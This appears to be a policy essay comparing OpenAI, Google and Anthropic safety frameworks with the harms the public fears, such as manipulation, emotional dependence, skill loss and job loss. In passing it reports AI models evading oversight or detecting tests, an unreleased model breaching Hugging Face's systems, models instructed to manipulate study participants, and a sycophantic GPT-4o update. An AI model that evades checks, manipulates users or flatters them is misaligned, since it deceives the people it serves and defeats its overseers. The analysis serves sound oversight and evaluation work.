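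Measurability is not clearly an obstacle, because all three companies already set thresholds for how far AI can take over one kind of job, AI research. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost. Google's is met if a model can do all the work of any of its teams that improve AI. OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement is met if a model is as useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

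The developers set these thresholds because they worry about AI progress outrunning human control, but they measure the replacement of skilled workers. They can measure it partly because they see what happens inside their own companies. A job-loss evaluation also has to predict how millions of other employers will react to a new model, which developers can't observe and which is harder than testing whether the model can do the work.

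### Google's two levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around Critical Capability Levels. For each type of risk, Google identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and defines the critical level as the minimum abilities a model would need to follow them.

Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels, which cover less serious harm at lower levels of ability. (OpenAI uses "Tracked" differently, for the risks it takes most seriously.) For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches the critical level if its help to people with low to medium resources adds expected harm on a severe scale. It reaches the tracked level if its help creates a material risk of attacks whose harm would be "significant but not severe".

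The other tracked level concerns a model's ability to understand its own situation and get around basic oversight. A model reaches it when Google can no longer rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control. At either tracked level, Google must assess the risk that remains after safeguards. At a critical level, Google must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

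Google's early-warning evaluations are meant to catch a model before it reaches a critical level. As an invented example, suppose a model reaches that level by completing all ten stages of a simulated cyberattack, and models typically gain two stages between full assessments. Google could set an alert at eight stages, so that a model would be unlikely to cross the critical level unnoticed. If models began to gain four stages between assessments, Google would need to test more often or lower the alert to six. Google does provide for both adjustments when progress speeds up.

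The lower level shows that a framework can include harms short of catastrophe. So far, though, Google has set tracked levels only for risks that already had a critical level or were closely connected to one, so the change has added few new risks to its list.

Google is also less explicit than OpenAI about how it chooses the risks on its list. Google says it considers a model's characteristics, internal lists of risks, staff expertise and outside research. An outsider can't use that description to work out whether job loss would qualify, as one can with OpenAI's criteria.

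### Anthropic's thresholds and risk reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds: known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic describes some of them in detail. For new weapons, the threat is an attack at least as harmful as COVID-19, carried out by a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes.

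In numerical terms, the threshold for automated research is also met when AI progress runs at twice the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the automation of research is a plausible cause of much of the increase. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and a threefold gain in the efficiency of algorithms, which combine to a ninefold increase (3 × 3). Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

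Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report in which it sets out its threat models, test results and safeguards and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. It doesn't say which test scores would show that a model has crossed a threshold, because it believes AI is changing too quickly for anyone to specify the right evaluations in advance. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the argument is good enough. An outside review is mandatory only when the trust that helps oversee the company requests one, or when a report both covers models that have crossed the automated research threshold and leaves out information that an independent researcher would consider important.

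This approach avoids relying on tests that models have outgrown, but outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic has kept to its own standard. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and recommends that third parties eventually judge the arguments.

OpenAI's more specific framework has a related weakness. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the 2025 version, praises the framework's clearer structure but objects that the passages on safeguards generally don't state how much assurance OpenAI needs. OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and its own leaders judge what is sufficient.

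### Compared with what?

The companies also have to decide what to compare a model with. If testers compared each model with the best one already on the market, every release might add only a little danger while the total kept growing. OpenAI avoids this in biology by using the tools of 2021 as its baseline, and Google compares its models with a world without generative AI. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has only the best models of 2023.

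Developers also consider competitors when they choose safeguards. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other company's. Google also considers whether a rival's model is as capable and less well protected, since its own release would then add less risk.

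Each of these decisions may be reasonable, because withholding a model does little good if people can get the same help elsewhere. But the fixed baseline then determines only whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and the threshold for release can still change depending on what other available models can do.

### What the law adds

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The Code's examples include risks to public mental health, economic security and democratic processes, as well as the concentration of power. This wider list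 matches the public's fears much more closely than any of the three companies' thresholds do.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53 (2025), is narrower. It requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Job loss of any size can't qualify, because wages aren't property and unemployment doesn't arise from one incident.

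The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 had a similar financial threshold but set the casualty threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The governor signed the bill after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, which emphasizes published frameworks and incident reports.

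In May, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had written a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for the Californian and European rules, while the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its own approach. The new document covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from one incident. If the Preparedness Framework's "thousands" of deaths means at least 2,000 and its "hundreds of billions" of dollars means at least $200 billion, the new thresholds are 40 times lower for deaths and 200 times lower for damage or losses. Anthropic also addresses California's SB 53 in separate documents.

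The law has changed OpenAI's list of risks as well as its definition of severity. Loss of control was not a Tracked Category in the Preparedness Framework, although several Research Categories covered parts of it. The governance framework defines three levels of it. At the middle level, a model does complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection by many kinds of test. OpenAI calls these levels exploratory, except for the parts about self-improvement.

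The same document has a heading for harmful manipulation but sets no levels for it, because OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may address it better than testing beforehand. A developer can therefore consider a risk because it is on a legal list, yet have no test for it that could stop a release.

The Code's requirement to look for further risks has had little visible effect on OpenAI's list. The company describes a broad assessment that draws on research, specialists and governments, but its governance framework covers only the four risks that the Code makes compulsory. Those four do not include economic security or public mental health.

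### Where public opinion enters

None of the three companies names public opinion as an input when it describes how it chooses risks. OpenAI relies on its own research and, where it thinks appropriate, on academics, independent specialists, industry bodies, the US government and legal requirements. Google relies on internal expertise and outside research. At Anthropic, staff specialists write the Risk Reports, and any outside reviewers must have significant experience evaluating dangerous AI abilities.

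The public can influence testing indirectly by electing the legislators who write the laws. That influence is weak in these cases because California's definition of catastrophe leaves out the three most common fears in Anthropic's survey. The public can also report problems. Under its safety incident procedure, OpenAI accepts user feedback and notices from the press, but these reports are about particular events and don't show which harms people want OpenAI to look for.

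In each Risk Report, Anthropic must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, a judgement that seems especially suited to public input. Experts can estimate the benefits and risks, but they have no special authority to decide how much danger other people should accept in exchange for faster research or cheaper software. Two Anthropic executives make the final decision on the report, and the company's procedure doesn't require them to find out what the public would accept.

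### What developers test in practice

Developers test for many harms that their frameworks don't cover. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of how the model handles conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the danger. For users under 18, OpenAI tests six areas: sexual content, eating disorders, emotional reliance, graphic violence, self-harm, and age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six.

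OpenAI builds many of these tests from real use. It collects difficult conversations, especially ones that its existing models handled badly, and measures how often a new model responds safely. The failure rates are therefore much higher than in ordinary use. OpenAI introduced this set after its older tests became so easy that they no longer distinguished between models.

Developers choose biological and cybersecurity tests differently. Specialists imagine a disaster that has not happened and work out which abilities it would require. Both methods can miss slow changes in society. A record of conversations can show that a chatbot encouraged a teenager to rely on it, but not that a firm stopped hiring junior staff or that a student's writing got worse over three years. Because those changes are gradual, they also don't fit a threat model that ends in a sudden disaster.

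Accidents can also lead developers to add tests. After an unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, and after early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level, OpenAI introduced alignment evaluations that a model must pass before employees can use it widely. OpenAI did this before it had rewritten its criteria. Its Preparedness Framework had treated several of the relevant behaviours as Research Categories, and in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

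Outside the companies, evaluations concentrate on everyday faults. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) used a language model to sort about 195,000 questions from widely used public benchmarks by the abilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice. More than half of the relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or developing AI without human help, which are central to fears of losing control of AI.

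Those counts exaggerate the neglect of catastrophic risks. A benchmark may need thousands of short questions to measure factual accuracy, while a single long task can reveal a lot about a model's ability to escape from a test environment. The researchers also looked only at public benchmarks, so their results show what other researchers can readily measure and compare but leave out the private tests that companies run.

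Academics have practical reasons to study everyday faults. Questions about facts or bias are easy to write, and a computer can score the answers. Publishing a detailed test of weapon-making could help an attacker. Outsiders also rarely have access to models that almost never refuse, like those OpenAI uses for its own dangerous-capability tests, so they may measure a model's safeguards when they want to measure its ability.

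The two sets of tests partly cover each other's gaps, but they have very different consequences. A company may be embarrassed by a poor score on a public benchmark of factual accuracy, but it may have to add safeguards before release if its model scores high on a weapons test. The Preparedness Framework does not require such safeguards for any result on emotional reliance or factual accuracy, although a company can choose to delay a release because of one.

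### The case for a short list

OpenAI defends its high bar for severe harm as a way to give the worst risks attention proportional to their size. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the new version's "sharper focus" as an improvement. Anthropic similarly wants its policy to concentrate on the catastrophic risks it considers most important.

Events in 2026 gave this argument some support by showing how much work a single serious risk can create. After the Hugging Face breach and the first warnings about Astra, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checked. No company could respond this way to 20 or 30 harms at once.

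Measurability also matters because holding back a model over a test that can't distinguish dangerous models from safe ones deprives users of a useful product without making anyone safer. A vague threshold also lets executives make whatever decision suits them.

The best reason to treat catastrophic risks differently may be that their harm cannot be undone. Anthropic could largely correct its models' poorer handling of conversations about suicide and self-harm by changing the system prompt, but it could not recall a pathogen made with a model's help.

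That distinction is not clear-cut, because a suicide is as irreversible for the person and their family as a death in an epidemic. The main differences are that suicides happen one at a time and that a developer can act after the first cases. OpenAI's definition of severe harm doesn't require the deaths to come from a single event, so thousands of separate deaths across a large user base could in principle meet it. California's definition excludes such deaths because it refers to a single incident. Among the harms that developers test for but don't treat as grounds for blocking a release, self-harm is harder to exclude under OpenAI's criteria than job loss.

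### When measurability decides what counts as a risk

Critics of narrow frameworks can accept all of this and still object to listing only measurable harms. Whether a test exists depends partly on whether someone has paid to develop it. Biology has expert-written questions, practical trials and years of refinement because developers made it a priority. If developers exclude a harm because it has no good test, they remove one of the main reasons to build one.

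Anthropic's policy shows how ease of measurement can narrow what a developer tests. Its threshold for automated research covers any field in which rapid progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power, including energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research. It expects models to be strongest there, fears that faster AI research could bring on the other dangers, and says the field is easier to assess.

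The measurability condition excludes some expert fears as well as public ones. The Delphi panel ranked power centralisation among the most serious risks. It has a plausible path to severe harm and could be very hard to reverse, but developers can learn little about it by questioning a model.

Developers also treat uncertainty differently depending on whether a risk is already on the list. When OpenAI couldn't tell whether Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, it took precautions as though the model had. But developers treat uncertainty about how much a model will contribute to unemployment or the concentration of power as a reason to leave those risks out. This difference is defensible if the harm is slow enough to correct later, but it is harder to defend for the concentration of power, because a group that gained lasting control could prevent the correction.

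In practice, developers relax the condition when they are worried enough. Anthropic has a threshold for sabotage even though it warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. OpenAI lists nuclear weapons as a Research Category while acknowledging that nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting.

The Research Categories suggest a way to answer the objection without letting unreliable tests block releases. For each category, OpenAI commits to developing a threat model, working towards rigorous evaluations and sharing summaries of its findings where feasible. The only condition for including a capability is that it could contribute to severe harm. Job loss and power centralisation could plausibly meet it, but neither is among the five categories OpenAI chose.

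## Testing for the harms people fear most

Few of the harms the public ranks highest can stop a release, but testers have found ways to measure at least part of each one. How much they can measure depends on where the harm appears. A tester can read a chatbot's reply to a person with delusions and judge whether it encourages the delusions, but lost skills and lost jobs don't show up in any single reply. For manipulation and emotional dependence, testers can spot a suspicious reply, but they also need to know how it affects the person who reads it.

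### Manipulation and misinformation

OpenAI and Google made opposite decisions about manipulation in 2025. OpenAI had tracked persuasion as one of four risks under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, but in April it began handling persuasion outside the framework. It now relies on its Model Spec (a document describing how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse. None of these measures requires a model to pass a persuasion test before release.

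In the same update, OpenAI introduced five criteria for tracked risks, including that the harm be instant or irreversible. Persuasion fits that criterion poorly because a changed opinion rarely causes instant harm and people can change their minds back. But some consequences are permanent, such as a vote cast or savings sent to a fraudster.

That September, Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, to a degree that could reasonably lead to severe harm. Google still calls the level exploratory. It expects the harm to develop relatively slowly and thinks society could defend itself, so it advises against security measures that would greatly slow innovation. But Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable before it puts a model that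 reaches the level on general release.

DeepMind tests for this ability with experiments on people. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) divides these experiments into three phases. Before the intervention, researchers recruit participants online and ask them to rate their opinion of a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement from 0 to 100.

During the intervention, the researchers randomly assign each person to one of three groups. One group reads cards that favour one side. The other two chat for at least five exchanges with a model that tries to win them over to one side. In one chat group, the model has a hidden goal but is instructed not to deceive anyone. In the other, it is instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. Because the cards are also one-sided, comparing the groups shows what a conversation with AI adds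 to one-sided information.

Afterwards, participants give their opinion again and make choices that seem to have real consequences. They can sign a petition, donate part of their bonus to a charity, stake it on their investment plan or spend it on a trial of the supplement. The charities, funds and supplements are fictional, and the researchers explain this at the end.

DeepMind reports efficacy, the model's success in changing beliefs and behaviour, as an odds ratio. Suppose 40% of people who chat with the model switch sides, compared with 25% of those who read the cards. The odds of switching are 0.40/0.60 = 0.67 in the chat group and 0.25/0.75 = 0.33 in the card group, so the odds ratio is 2. DeepMind separately measures propensity, or how often the model attempts manipulation, by having another AI model search the transcripts for eight tactics.

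*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) used this design to test Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one of the tactics when it was instructed to use them, and 8.8% did when it was given only a hidden goal.

The extra manipulation did not reliably change more minds. On public policy, people in both chat groups were more likely than card readers to change their opinion or agree to sign a petition, but the two chat groups did not differ significantly. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, and attacks on other groups of people with more. These correlations don't show which tactics work, because the model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting. Counting manipulative phrases is easy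 to automate, but these results show that it can't replace an experiment on people.

Results also varied by subject and country. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where in one comparison it did worse than the cards. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A model that passes in one setting could therefore fail in another.

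Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a smaller version of the experiment, which contributed to a release decision. The 610 participants, all in Britain, could sign a petition or donate to a cause. Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did on most measures, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it did not come near Google's alert threshold. It did use manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google gave more weight to how much the model influenced people than to how often it used these tactics, because its critical level concerns what a model can achieve, and concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached that level.

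That conclusion is reasonable for an early test, but the evidence was limited. At most 421 people could have talked to each model. If about 40% of them changed their minds, a gap between the models would have needed to exceed 6 or 7 percentage points to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a modest increase in manipulative ability. It also left out India and did not use the measures on which the model later proved most effective.

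A model's persuasive ability is also separate from its willingness to help someone persuade others to do harm. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to argue for harmful positions on subjects such as radicalisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent models almost always refused, but Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, without jailbreaking. Before the model's release, outside testers hired by Google had sent it about 75,000 prompts on subjects including extremism and found few overtly harmful answers. The two teams asked for different things, and each result alone would have given a developer a very different impression of the model.

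### Persuasion in the laboratory and in daily life

The strongest evidence that AI is persuasive comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and several universities. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. Each person then exchanged messages with either a leading AI model or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

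| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but this narrowed the AI's lead only slightly.

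AI also persuaded people to give more money than professional canvassers did. In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, while professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

Speed and volume seem to explain most of the AI's advantage. It wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match the debaters', its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive it was. The AI normally made about 37 such claims, but 12 when slowed down.

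This finding links persuasion to misinformation, because false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that their partner had made things up. Users therefore can't be the main safeguard against a persuasive model that gets its facts wrong. Accuracy varied widely between models, so developers can measure and improve it. The most useful test would check a model's claims while it is trying to win an argument, since a model that answers quiz questions correctly might still invent facts to support its case.

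When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. AI's effect on donations was also no longer detectable about four and a half months after the donation experiment.

In ordinary use, persuasion may be much weaker from the start. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

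The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary), compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects equal 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through a political argument.

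Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more broadly that the persuasive power seen in studies has not appeared in the real world. Studies still find large effects. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found in experiments with 19,145 people that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on behaviour as well as opinion.

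These findings are compatible if the main obstacle to persuasion is getting people's attention. A voter can ignore what a chatbot says about politics, but someone who asks for investment advice or confides in an AI companion has chosen to listen. So laboratory tests are probably a better guide to fraud and bad financial advice than to elections. However, the eight-week experiment covered only one policy. Even a shift of 1 point could matter in a close vote if one company's chatbot pushed millions of people the same way.

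Developers still treat the results very differently. Google could hold back a model that reached its manipulation threshold, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also assesses manipulation under the company's safety framework. OpenAI has no manipulation threshold. Anthropic has them but judged a high score by Mythos 5.1 inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people. Testing real people would have been slower but would have avoided that weakness.

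### Emotional dependence and mental health

Most tests for emotional harm examine the model's replies rather than the people who receive them. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI added two subjects to its standard tests for every new model. One is emotional reliance, in which a user becomes attached to the model at the expense of relationships, obligations or wellbeing. The other is mental health emergencies that don't involve suicide, such as psychosis and mania. The tests already covered suicide and self-harm.

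OpenAI first wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, with advice from mental health specialists. For example, if a user says they would rather talk to AI than to people, a good reply is friendly but encourages contact with others. If a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, a good reply takes their fear seriously without confirming the belief.

For each subject, testers then assembled more than 1,000 conversations likely to produce bad replies. An automated grader checked whether each reply followed the guide. Clinicians separately compared a smaller number of the new model's replies with those of GPT-4o, an older model.

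| Subject | Automated score, August and October versions of GPT-5 | Reduction in bad replies compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50%, 97% | 42% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27%, 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77%, 91% | 52% |

The automated scores suggest a greater improvement than the clinicians found. On emotional reliance, for instance, the share of replies that failed the automated test dropped from 50% to 3%, a reduction of 94%. The comparison isn't exact, because the clinicians used a different older model as their baseline. But OpenAI also uses its guides to train the model, so the replies may have improved faster by the guides' standards than by the clinicians'.

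The clinicians often disagreed with each other too, reaching the same verdict on a reply between 71% and 77% of the time. If half the replies were bad, two clinicians guessing at random would agree 50% of the time, so the clinicians' agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

This disagreement makes small changes in the scores hard to interpret. A rise from 27% to 92% is far too large to come from differences in clinical opinion, but a fall from 97% to 94% might mean only that the new model handles a few debatable cases differently. A developer could reasonably delay a launch over a large fall but only investigate a small one.

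Results in 2026 improved for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra but declined for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic responded by changing the system prompt, which shows that such a result can alter a product even when it doesn't stop the launch.

OpenAI has said that behaviour of this kind can block a release, although its Preparedness Framework doesn't cover it. In April 2025, the company withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had no specific test for the problem before launch. Some expert testers had sensed that something was slightly wrong, but the company gave more weight to favourable results from other tests and from users. It promised that behaviour problems would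 be grounds for stopping future launches, even when other measurements looked good.

Users can also become dependent on a model that gives good replies. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports on 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. People who used it more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with others. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation, but participants chose how long to talk, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more.

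A developer could run a similar trial before release and limit how much randomly chosen participants use the model. But four weeks is a long delay for a company in a close race, and many cases of dependence may take longer to develop. Testing the model's replies is faster and can prevent it from encouraging dependence, but it can't show how many people will become dependent anyway.

### Loss of skill and independent thought

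Cognitive dependency is harder to find in a transcript because a good reply may still be harmful. When a model writes a clear, accurate essay at a student's request, the student may learn less. To find out, researchers have to test what the student can do without the AI.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with their usual materials, some with a standard chatbot built on GPT-4, and some with a tutoring version that gave hints prepared with teachers and avoided giving away answers. During practice, students with the standard chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the tutoring version scored 127% higher.

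All the students then sat an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the standard chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while the tutoring group scored about the same as those without AI. The standard chatbot would have passed a test that measured only the quality of the students' work during practice. Both chatbots used the same underlying model, so the harm came largely from how the product presented its help.

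Adults learning at work can have the same problem. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), an Anthropic study, gave 52 programmers tasks using a software library they didn't know. Those with an AI assistant later averaged 50% on a quiz about the library, compared with 67% for those without one. The group with the assistant didn't finish significantly faster either. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to learn more than those who had it write the code.

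The people in both experiments were learning a skill. There is less evidence that AI erodes skills people already have, but one study suggests it can. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one such growth fell from 28.4% before the clinics introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards.

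That is a worrying fall, since a missed growth can become a cancer. But the researchers compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the difference. The AI was also a specialised image-recognition system rather than a chatbot. Many survey respondents were probably worried that years of using chatbots would make people worse at forming their own opinions, and no experiment has yet lasted long enough to show whether this happens.

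Before release, testers can at least check whether a model supports learning when a user wants to learn. Sturgeon and colleagues (2025) built a set of tests called *HumanAgencyBench*, in which AI models play the users and also grade the replies. One test checks whether a model encourages learning, and another checks whether it leaves important decisions to the user. They found that support for human agency was low to moderate overall and varied widely between developers. Such tests need few enough resources to run on every model, but they can't measure whether real users lose skills such as algebra, because the users are simulated.

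A trial with people would be more convincing but would need many participants. Suppose quiz scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 17-point difference like the one among the programmers, researchers would need about 2 × (2.8 × 20 / 17)² ≈ 22 people in each group. (The 2.8 reflects the usual standards for statistical significance and power.) Scores will usually differ much less between people using a new model and people using its predecessor than between people with and without AI. Detecting a 3-point difference would take about 700 people per group.

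Testing every model this way would be wasteful. A developer could instead run a large trial once a year, or whenever it changes how a product helps students, and use the cheaper test in between. None of the three companies' frameworks has a threshold for loss of skill. The Turkish results suggest a bad score would usually be a reason to redesign the product for learners rather than to withhold the model from everyone.

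### Job loss

Some of the most elaborate tests relate to the public's leading fear, job loss, but they measure how well models do work tasks, not how AI affects employment. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) has tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compared the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. When OpenAI published the test, these graders had rated the best model's work as good as or better than the expert's in just under half of the comparisons.

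The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), published a month later by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, gave a very different impression. Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animations, architectural plans and video games. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

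The models were of the same generation, so the gap mostly reflects the choice of tasks and the standard for success. GDPval supplies clear instructions and the necessary files, and its tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. The freelance projects took about 29 hours on average and often required many files that had to work together. Models have improved greatly since both tests appeared, but the contrast still shows that the choice of test can determine whether a fair summary of the results is that AI can do half of professional work or almost none of it.

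Newer models still struggle with complete assignments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of general benchmarks. The models tended to stop at their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. But two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

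Epoch AI is a single employer with unusual work, so its results don't describe the whole economy. But they show why an employer may keep someone even when a model can mostly do their individual tasks, because a person still has to define the assignment, notice when the first answer isn't good enough and take responsibility for the result.

Even a perfect test of how much work AI can do wouldn't predict how many people lose their jobs, because employment also depends on demand. Suppose AI does 40% of the work at a design firm with ten employees, so six people can now produce what ten did. If orders stay the same, four jobs disappear. If lower prices bring in two-thirds more orders, the firm needs ten people again (6 × 1.67 ≈ 10).

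Labour data from 2026 are mixed, as one might expect if ability is only one of several causes. In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement of workers. The Banque de France (October 2026), in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in the total number of employees. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

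People may still be right to fear for their jobs. Employers may take years to reorganise around a new technology, and a slowdown in hiring could be the first stage of larger job losses. But test scores have risen much faster than employment has changed, so a high score on professional tasks is a poor predictor of unemployment in the next year or two.

These scores don't delay releases, but they could help governments if developers reported them by occupation and included the cost of checking the AI's work. Combined with payroll and hiring records, the scores might help predict which jobs will change next, and an evaluator could later check those predictions.

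### What prompted the tests

Public opinion surveys don't seem to have prompted any of the main company tests directly. OpenAI's mental health tests, GDPval and Google's manipulation level all appeared before Anthropic began its national survey in November 2025. Earlier polls may have influenced developers, but other causes are easier to trace.

Incidents and legal action were probably the main reasons for the mental health tests. OpenAI learned from the sycophantic update of April 2025 that it had launched a model without testing for a behaviour that mattered to vulnerable users. In August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI and alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their son. OpenAI announced its new standard tests two months later. It said they came from work with clinicians and didn't mention the lawsuit, so the link between the lawsuit and the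 tests is an inference from the timing.

Law may have had more influence on manipulation testing. The European Union published its Code of Practice, which covers harmful manipulation, in July 2025, and Google DeepMind added its manipulation level in September. The company attributed the addition to its work with experts in industry, academia and government. It had also studied manipulation before then, and the experiment draws on a list of manipulative tactics that its researchers published in 2024.

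Tests of paid work have a commercial as well as a scientific purpose, because customers want to know what they are buying. The main studies of skill loss came from university researchers, doctors and a small team at Anthropic, and none was a condition of releasing a model.

A family that has lost a child can point to particular conversations, and a court can demand to see them. There is no such transcript when a graduate never gets a first interview or a doctor slowly becomes less observant. These harms are therefore less likely to produce the lawsuits and headlines that lead a company to add a test, even when they affect far more people.

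## How other fields have combined public and expert rankings

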